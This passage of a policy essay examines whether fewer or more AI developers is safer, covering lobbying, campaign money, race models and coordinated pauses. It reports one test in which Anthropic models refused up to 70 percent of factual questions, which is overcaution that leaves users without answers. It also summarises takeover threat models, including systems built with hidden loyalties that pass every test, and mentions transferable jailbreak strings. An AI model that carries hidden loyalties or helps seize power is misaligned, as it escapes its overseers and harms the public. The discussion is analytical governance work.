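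Zingales offers two explanations for such low spending. Companies may need little money to win a favourable rule because the people who would lose from it are numerous and disorganised. Or companies may have better ways to gain influence than paying for it. He compares them to a Mafia boss, whose power nobody would measure by the size of his bribes. He recommends looking at what companies get instead of what they spend.

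That advice makes the theory harder to test, because both high and low spending can count as signs of power. A favourable decision does not prove influence either. Zingales cites the Federal Trade Commission's decision to drop its search case against Google, although a leaked staff report had found that Google broke the law. Employees of Google and associated companies visited the White House 427 times between January 2009 and October 2015. But the Justice Department sued over Google's search business in 2020 and won in 2024. If Google's influence did stop the first case, it delayed a federal lawsuit over search by more than seven years but did not prevent one. Such a delay is valuable in a market where a lead reinforces itself.

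### Expert staff and research money

A company can influence officials through the prospect of a job after they leave office. Robert Rubin ran the US Treasury in the late 1990s while it pushed to repeal a law that stood in the way of Citigroup's merger with an insurance company. He left in July 1999 and joined Citigroup three months later on $15 million a year. Such influence doesn't require an agreement in advance, because officials who expect to work in an industry later have a reason to stay on good terms with it. That reason is stronger when the industry has few employers. Only a handful of companies hire people to train frontier models, so this influence could be unusually strong in AI.

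People also move from industry into government. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, names Scott Kupor and Emil Michael as vice chairs of the Trump administration's AI task force. Kupor used to be a managing partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael was a senior executive at Uber. A government that refused to hire from industry would have trouble finding people who understand the technology. The risk is that these officials share the industry's assumptions about which rules are reasonable, even if they don't want to favour their former employers.

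Universities have a similar problem. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

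Company funding probably has more effect on which subjects researchers study than on what they conclude. The funding does not show that their research is wrong, and researchers who receive it have published plenty of criticism. But an academic who needs thousands of chips for an experiment may have to ask a company for them, and the company can decline projects that might embarrass it. In December 2020 the researcher Timnit Gebru left Google after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove her name from it. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.

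### Governments as customers

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following month OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 a year. Such a low price makes sense if agencies will later find it hard to switch suppliers, though the companies may also have wanted prestige or the administration's goodwill.

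When a government relies on a company's service, the company may end up making decisions normally left to states. SpaceX's Starlink satellites carried much of the Ukrainian army's communications after Russia's invasion in 2022. Elon Musk later confirmed that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate the service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. No election or treaty had given him a say in the war. Governments can reduce this dependence by buying from several suppliers, which is easier when several good ones exist.

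### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page agreement that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and leaves the companies to police themselves. Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding".

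The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to dates for each commitment. By 31 December, each must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) criticises the lack of penalties.

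Safety duties can favour incumbents because the costs of auditors, monitoring staff and board reviews are largely fixed, so they weigh most on small companies. The cost of complying with data rules in many countries has the same effect. Large companies may also shape the duties to fit what they already do. Leading the Future, a campaign network funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, argues that regulation in general entrenches incumbents. Its donors have a financial interest in light regulation, but that does not make the argument wrong.

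The best-documented complaint of this kind concerns a related policy, the framework for reviewing powerful models before release that the White House completed in August. The White House showed the framework to selected technology companies but did not publish it, and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to ask for its publication, arguing that secrecy strengthens the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing the rules. This complaint is hard to answer because developers cannot prepare for a review if they have never seen its rules.

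The same complaint is weaker against the accord, which is public and places duties only on the companies that signed it. It adds no costs for start-ups, or for Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign. The accord would start to favour incumbents if Congress extended the same duties to every developer, or if large customers refused to buy from anyone without an audit. Lawmakers can limit the first risk by exempting smaller companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

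The accord's omissions fit Zingales's loop better. After a run of serious AI safety failures, the companies responsible for the technology got an agreement with no penalties. But they did not all want the same thing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The administration also had its own reasons to oppose heavy regulation, including competition with China, so the companies may not have needed much influence to get a light agreement.

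### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, but on opposing sides. Most of the money went through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) traces the spending to political divisions within the AI industry.

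Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a national law that would override state AI laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that it received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wanted stricter rules, and Anthropic gave its non-profit arm $40 million. By Gage's count, groups on Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million and groups favouring stricter rules spent $44.4 million, for a total of $72.3 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker's total of $79 million.

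Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. Gage counts three such races, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only the South Carolina Senate race. The network's backers had already begun to retreat. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, and the network reported no new donations for the third quarter. It ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent.

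The election results do not establish that money failed, or that the side with more of it won. Democrats won by a landslide and gained more than 40 House seats. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost, as would be expected if the national swing decided these races. The most expensive contest was an earlier Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for aggressive federal regulation.

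Voters' views of AI seem to have limited the influence of the industry's campaign spending. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centres had been a major or crucial factor in their vote. However, people often say yes when a pollster suggests a reason, and Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. He expects Congress to pass strong AI legislation in 2027, partly because its members have less reason to fear the industry's campaign groups, though Trump would still have to sign it.

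These elections are evidence against a simple version of the loop, in which the richest companies get the rules they want. They are weaker evidence against Zingales's version, because he thinks that rich individuals matter more than companies in campaign finance and that companies get more from quieter methods. The division within the AI industry is more relevant to his theory, since he expects concentration to increase political power partly by leaving fewer conflicting interests within an industry. AI has few leading companies, but two of them had close ties to opposing campaigns.

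### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

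This case looks more like AIER's worry than Zingales's. Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable private companies, tried to set conditions on the government, its largest potential customer, and failed. Its lobbying budget, its technical lead and the government's need for good models were not enough to prevent the designation. The government could act partly because it had other suppliers. If Anthropic had been the only company with a frontier model, excluding it would have harmed the Pentagon much more.

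The designation did not ruin Anthropic, which held the largest share sale on record less than two months after the ruling. But other developers have seen that restricting military use can bring a public penalty. A state that can punish one company and reward its rivals may get political loyalty from all of them. The cycle between economic and political power then depends on the government's favour rather than the companies' money.

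It is also unclear who should set limits on military AI. If a private company can limit how an elected government uses its army, the company has power that voters never gave it. But a government that accepts no outside limits on military AI removes one possible check on its own misuse of the technology.

### Coups that need few people

Zingales observes that the largest companies cannot wage war or legally detain people. He also notes that autocrats can control an army only while ordinary soldiers stay loyal to their commanders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this need for loyalty.

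A traditional coup requires many people to take part or at least stand aside. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Larger plots are also harder to keep secret. If each plotter has a 5 percent chance of exposing the plan, a group of ten has about a 60 percent chance of keeping it secret (0.95¹⁰), but a group of 100 has less than a 1 percent chance. Real plotters influence one another, so these odds are only a rough guide.

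Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could reduce the number of people needed to seize power. A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems they sell to the armed forces, so that the systems pass every test and later act on the company's behalf. Or a few people inside a company or government could keep exclusive use of AI that far surpasses humans at hacking, planning, persuasion and weapons design, and build up their power until nobody could stop them. The last two routes are easier when there are few developers, because fewer people have to conspire and outsiders have no equally good AI to help detect or resist them.

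The argument holds only if AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, governments hand that work over, and the systems reliably obey the plotters. For the third route, the plotters also need a long lead over everyone else. The recent three-month leads between public models seem short for a seizure of power, though AI-accelerated research could lengthen them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to doubt the second condition. They argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that people will keep control of important decisions. Armies do test equipment for years, and generals have reasons to oppose systems that would replace them. But a war or an arms race could shorten those tests. Control of the communications network and a few units in the capital might also be enough for a coup, without a fully automated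 army.

AI systems could also refuse to help with a power grab. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The company wants such refusals to help prevent power grabs, as soldiers' refusals have in the past. This protection works only if the training succeeds and nobody with access to the model secretly changes it. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties and that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. An army would also have to accept AI that may disobey orders, which is close to what the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting about.

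### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose political power even if nobody tried to take it. Surveys of AI risk such as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) call this kind of danger systemic, because it can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the main argument.

One argument is that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A company that treats its workers badly may lose them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, emigrate or refuse orders. The American federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, most of which fall on people's work. If AI did nearly all of that work, the government would depend on taxes from the AI's owners and have more reason to listen to them. People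 could still vote, but the owners would have more money to influence what voters read and what politicians propose. These effects could reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments with income from natural resources have less reason to invest in their people, and that income from AI could have the same effect. The evidence from oil is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, while Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil had hindered democracy since about 1980. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of government income, at least while most citizens still work.

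Pensioners are another counterexample. They do little paid work and cannot threaten to strike, yet they are among the most powerful groups in many democracies because they vote. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners used to work, and that they live in societies where other people's work still matters. Nobody knows whether the right to vote would still give people power in a country that needed almost no one's cooperation.

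The argument also assumes that AI will replace most labour rather than just change it, and that people will keep handing over decisions even as they see their influence shrink. Good AI advisers could help citizens notice the problem and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would make this difficult, because a company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that did not, and a country that did so might fall behind its rivals. Unlike the coup scenarios, gradual disempowerment does not require a monopoly. Splitting one dominant developer into ten might spread its profits more widely, but each would still have a reason to replace its workers.

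## Whether AI is safer with fewer developers or more

Ten developers would also have to compete with one another, and a developer in a hurry may skip safety work. The main safety argument for having few developers is that it would make such a race less likely. The main argument against is that a developer without rivals faces less pressure to be careful.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions take time, so a team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is small, teams differ little in skill,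 so a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by skipping precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams race with e and μ both at 1, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. If both take full precautions, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win. If one team cuts its safety level to 0.9, it wins about 60 percent of the time and its AI is safe in 90 percent of those cases, so its chance of a safe win rises to about 54 percent. The other team has the same incentive, and both keep cutting until a further cut would no longer raise their own chance of a safe win.

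A small cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth es to the team. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races that the team would have won anyway, which is one race in n. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ equals 1/n, which gives:

s = μ/(en)

With two teams, each therefore stops at a safety level of 0.5, and with five, each stops at 0.2. When more teams compete, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks. If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions.

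Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster, in percent, when μ is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 50 | 80 | 0 | 60 |
| Only its own skill | 67 | 83 | 56 | 72 |
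| Every team's skill | 67 | 83 | 42 | 67 |

In this table, adding teams always raises the risk and reducing hostility between them always lowers it. Risk is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals', which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When every team's skill is public, the most skilled team wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows. That lead averages a third of μ with two teams and a sixth of μ with five.

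More teams can also make the race safer. If μ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team seldom wins against four others. But if all the teams know one another's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 10 percent with two teams to 22 percent with five.

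The model cannot be used to test whether a monopolist would be careless, because it is built so that a team with no rivals gains nothing from speed and takes full precautions. The race also has a single finish line and no customers, courts or regulators, whereas real developers release new AI models every few months and can often repair a fault after release. The model's percentages are therefore no guide to the actual danger. The more useful result is that the effect of adding a developer depends on how hostile the developers are and how much they know about one another.

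### Safety as a collective action problem

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked why developers would take too few precautions even if they all wanted to be careful. Companies usually make safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, victims sue and regulators intervene. Askell and colleagues argue that these incentives are weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never used it. A company also cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

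Suppose two developers earn $10 billion each if both test their models thoroughly, and $8 billion each if both rush, because accidents drive customers away. If only one rushes, it earns $12 billion and the other earns $5 billion. Each developer earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn $8 billion instead of $10 billion. A $4 billion penalty for rushing would solve this collective action problem. If its rival tested, a developer would then earn $8 billion by rushing and $10 billion by testing. If its rival rushed, it would earn $4 billion by rushing and $5 billion by testing.

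Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not abandon safety because regulation and lawsuits make carelessness expensive. On this account, the rules matter more than the number of competitors, and companies can still compete on everything except safety.

Developers can more easily cooperate without penalties when they trust one another and have a lot to gain if everyone is careful or a lot to lose if everyone is careless. It also helps if a developer loses little by being careful when others aren't, and gains little by cheating. A small group can probably build trust more easily, since each member can watch the others. But one developer that expects to win everything by cheating can still ruin the arrangement.

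### Long races and close rivals

Askell and colleagues cite work by Yves Breitmoser and others (2010) that models research as a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. These races tend to produce one established leader, and a leader far in front has less reason to give up safety for speed. But Ulrich Doraszelski showed in 2003 that companies that have fallen behind will, under some conditions, invest more to catch up.

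In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues found that the length of the race matters too. In a short race, developers who ignore safety tend to win, and regulation may be necessary. In a longer race, society would benefit under some conditions if developers took more risks. Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri (2020) found that a winner-takes-all race limits the number of competitors by itself, because only the strongest teams think it worth entering.

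Together these models suggest that how far ahead the leader is matters at least as much as the number of developers. If a safety review takes six weeks, a developer three months ahead can finish it and still release first, but one only two weeks ahead cannot. Merging several weaker developers would do little to ease competition between two strong ones.

Even two companies can race hard, as Boeing and Airbus did. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus had begun winning orders for a more efficient version of its A320. Two 737 MAXs later crashed, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule in ways that compromised safety. They also blamed the American regulator for leaving too much of the checking to Boeing.

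### What a monopoly would lose

A monopolist has no rival to beat, but its customers cannot switch to another supplier if its product is poor. Vipra and Korinek argued that regulators therefore need to set safety standards in a concentrated AI market, as they do for electricity companies. They also warned that monopoly profits could fund faster development, so removing competition might not slow progress toward more dangerous models.

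Studies of other industries suggest that competition makes products safer when customers are the ones harmed. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor and colleagues studied English hospitals after a 2006 reform let patients choose between them. Prices were fixed, so hospitals had to compete on quality, and death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and colleagues, used 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found the opposite effect. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars, which was what drivers wanted, but other people had to breathe the fumes.

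AI can harm both its customers and third parties. A business will notice if an AI agent deletes its files, and can switch to another. But a customer loses nothing directly when someone else uses the same model to plan an attack, and may even prefer a model with fewer restrictions. Competition is therefore likely to make AI more reliable without making it much harder to misuse.

Relying on one developer would also create a single point of failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. If most businesses used one AI model, an error in it could cause equally widespread disruption. Suppose there were three models, each with an independent 2 percent chance of failing in a given month. At least one would fail in about 6 percent of months, but all three would fail in the same month only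 about once in 125,000 months.

Real models are less independent than that, because developers use similar methods and data. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues designed strings of text that broke the safeguards of open-weight models, and found that the same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and less often on Claude. Three companies selling similar models therefore offer less protection than the calculation suggests.

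Having other developers as a backup doesn't help with disasters that a single developer can cause. Suppose each developer has a 1 percent chance a year of releasing a model that helps someone cause a pandemic. With one developer the annual risk is 1 percent, and with ten it is almost 10 percent. This argument for fewer developers holds even if developers aren't racing each other, as long as the remaining developer is no more careless than the others were. Korinek and Vipra accept that governments may have to sacrifice some competition if AI becomes dangerous enough.

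However, a monopoly's mistakes could be harder for outsiders to discover. Rivals have the skill to find faults in each other's models and a commercial reason to publicise them. They also give worried employees somewhere else to work. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competing company, which they could not have done if one developer had controlled all the necessary chips. Their company also added another competitor to the race to build advanced AI.

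### What developers promise if a rival goes ahead

Developers' own safety policies show that they expect competition to affect their caution. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company handles the most serious risks, has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

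In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In a statement that Firstpost quotes, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

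The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), calls this a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning roughly one that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research, in two situations:

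- Anthropic has a clear lead. It will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a race is most dangerous, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause. The first promise also resembles how the leading team behaves in the race model, taking only the precautions its lead allows.

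The change may have damaged the trust that cooperation requires. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. If other developers draw the same conclusion, each has less reason to keep its own promises.

These clauses are better evidence of what developers might do under pressure than of what they have done, and they do not establish that competition has made any particular model less safe. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A company can also blame competitors when it wants to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons.

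Anthropic nonetheless announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. The pause is evidence against the claim that competition makes caution impossible. But a developer gives up less by pausing releases than by pausing development, because it can still use an unreleased model for its own research. It is also too early to know whether Anthropic would continue the pause if a competitor overtook it.

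### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. One former tester said some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing, which suggests a few days may be too short.

OpenAI says better reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It says it built automated tests to keep up, while continuing slower examinations by experts. Testing times could therefore have fallen without OpenAI cutting corners, since automated tests may do in hours what once took weeks, and a small update may need less testing than an entirely new model such as GPT-4.

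OpenAI's testing times fit the race model. The company tested GPT-4 for months when it had a long lead, and tested later models faster when it had close competitors. But its methods and products also changed over the same period, so this one company's history is not enough to isolate the effect of competition.

Testing less often can even be an improvement. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Better evidence would come from recording how many serious faults each extra week of testing finds, and whether developers release models before that number is close to zero.

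### Different grades in the same market

Independent ratings allow a comparison between developers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published grades from a panel of experts:

| Developer | Overall safety grade, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− |
| xAI | D |
| Meta | D |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | F |
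| DeepSeek | F |

These developers competed in much the same market but received very different grades, so competition does not fully determine how careful a company is. Meta was far richer than Anthropic, so money does not explain the differences either. The three developers with the best grades were among the leaders in capability. A lead may give companies time for safety work, or good management may improve both safety and capability.

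The grades rely heavily on what companies publish, which puts secretive companies at a disadvantage even if their models are safe. Chinese developers also have different disclosure rules and customs. Most importantly, a comparison at one moment cannot show how any of these companies would behave with fewer competitors. To learn that, researchers would need to follow the same companies as their leads grew and shrank.

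### Rivals that test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of the questions but made more mistakes. Each company therefore published information about its competitor's models that would not have existed under a monopoly.

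*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists this exercise among several ways that competitors could work together. They could also report accidents to one another, share computing capacity for safety research or agree to pause at certain thresholds. Some developers already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed that year to share some safety information, but published few details of how this works.

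Competition does not prevent all cooperation on safety. However, the 2025 tests used models that were already on sale, so neither company had to delay a release or reveal a future product. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether competitors would cooperate if they lost customers by doing so. Fear of antitrust law may discourage more ambitious joint work. All six members of the forum were American.

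### One national or allied project

Some people want governments to replace the race with a single project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow gradually and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Companies and governments would join to get access to advanced chips. Belfield argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier AI to big technology companies or to one state.

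Better security is one of the main attractions of having fewer developers. The research organisation RAND describes five levels of protection for AI models. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, no company had reached the third, which should usually stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not the most capable states. A government could guard a few sites more heavily than companies guard theirs, but it would also be concentrating its secrets there. The military guarded the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

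A merged project could also gain a longer lead. By the estimates given earlier, the five leading American developers together used the equivalent of about six million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies owned about one million. With no close competitor, the project could spend months on testing if it chose caution over speed, but a government that feared China might use all its computing power to go faster.

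The race model shows why fewer competitors might not be safer. Suppose five companies are only mildly hostile, with e at 0.2, and two national projects replace them, each of which would consider the other's success a disaster (e = 1). With μ at 1, the chances of disaster in percent are:

| What each team knows | Five companies, e = 0.2 | Two states, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0 | 50 |
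| Only its own skill | 54 | 67 |
| Every team's skill | 39 | 67 |

The extra hostility outweighs the smaller number of teams in every row. The values of e are invented, and the United States and China are already competing through their companies, so a national project might add less hostility than this. But Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project would provoke a response from other states, perhaps sabotage. Belfield's version includes allies from the start and plans for later agreements with adversaries, which could reduce the hostility if the adversaries believed the offer.

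In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote research on AI-enabled coups, considered a single Western project to build advanced AI. They found its effects on security and on the race with China unclear, and opposed it mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Sharing control among several governments would reduce that danger, but it could also slow decisions and give spies more targets.

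A government that ran the only advanced AI project would also have to judge its own work. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because of that conflict. An AI project would need inspectors with the authority to stop it and the expertise to understand its models, but most people with that expertise would probably work for the project.

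## Agreements between developers to slow down, and the law against them

Developers could also slow down without merging, by agreeing to stop at the same time. This would remove much of the pressure to cut corners, but it would also be an agreement between competitors to produce less, which American antitrust law treats about as severely as price-fixing. When the leaders of four developers publicly favoured a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, subscribers sued the four companies within a week.

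### What a joint pause needs

If the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops all development for six months, a rival that carries on will catch up after three months and finish three months ahead. The best model in the world will then have improved by three months' worth of progress instead of six, and a possibly less careful company will be in the lead.

Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI that designs its own successors, likewise argues that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating a wider process for deciding what to do next (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A lone pause could achieve more if followers were learning mainly from the leader's released models, because they would have nothing new to copy.

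Public appeals have not solved this problem. In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's main condition for a pause is that several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stop on the same terms. Each must also be able to check that the others have stopped. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

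The trigger for a pause could be a test result, such as a model completing a whole AI research project without help. If the trigger is vague, developers will argue about it just when they need to act. If nobody has defined when the pause ends, people may lose patience and resume work before anyone has fixed the problem. Someone independent has to judge whether the trigger has been met and whether the pause can end, since every developer profits from finding its own model safe and a rival's dangerous.

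Verification is technically hard because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Suppose a developer could gain $6 billion by secretly training through the pause, and would lose $10 billion if inspectors caught it. If p is the chance that they catch it, cheating pays on average when:

6(1 − p) > 10p

This is true whenever p is below 37.5 percent. With a penalty of only $2 billion, cheating would be profitable at any p below 75 percent, so a pause with weak inspections needs heavy penalties.

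The delay could be valuable. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, a six-month pause would postpone a nearly threefold increase in task length. But developers might recover some of the lost time afterwards if they kept buying chips during the pause.

### Alaga and Schuett's scheme

Felstead considers the most developed proposal to be one by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two researchers on AI governance. Their scheme, called coordinated pausing, has five steps:

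1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to make it safe.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

The versions of the scheme differ in who can make a developer stop. Suppose testing shows that developer A's new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and developer B is training a similar model. In the voluntary version, B hears about the result and decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to stop. In the auditor-run version, A and B have signed separate contracts with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells both to pause. In the contractual version, A and B have signed an agreement with each other,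 so B would break its promise to A by continuing.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to slow its research does not violate Section 1, even if the company is large and its customers dislike the delay.

Nearly every business contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, or "per se", without asking whether the companies had good reasons. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to limit output. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake a fifth fewer loaves, the price of bread will rise much as it would if they had agreed to raise it.

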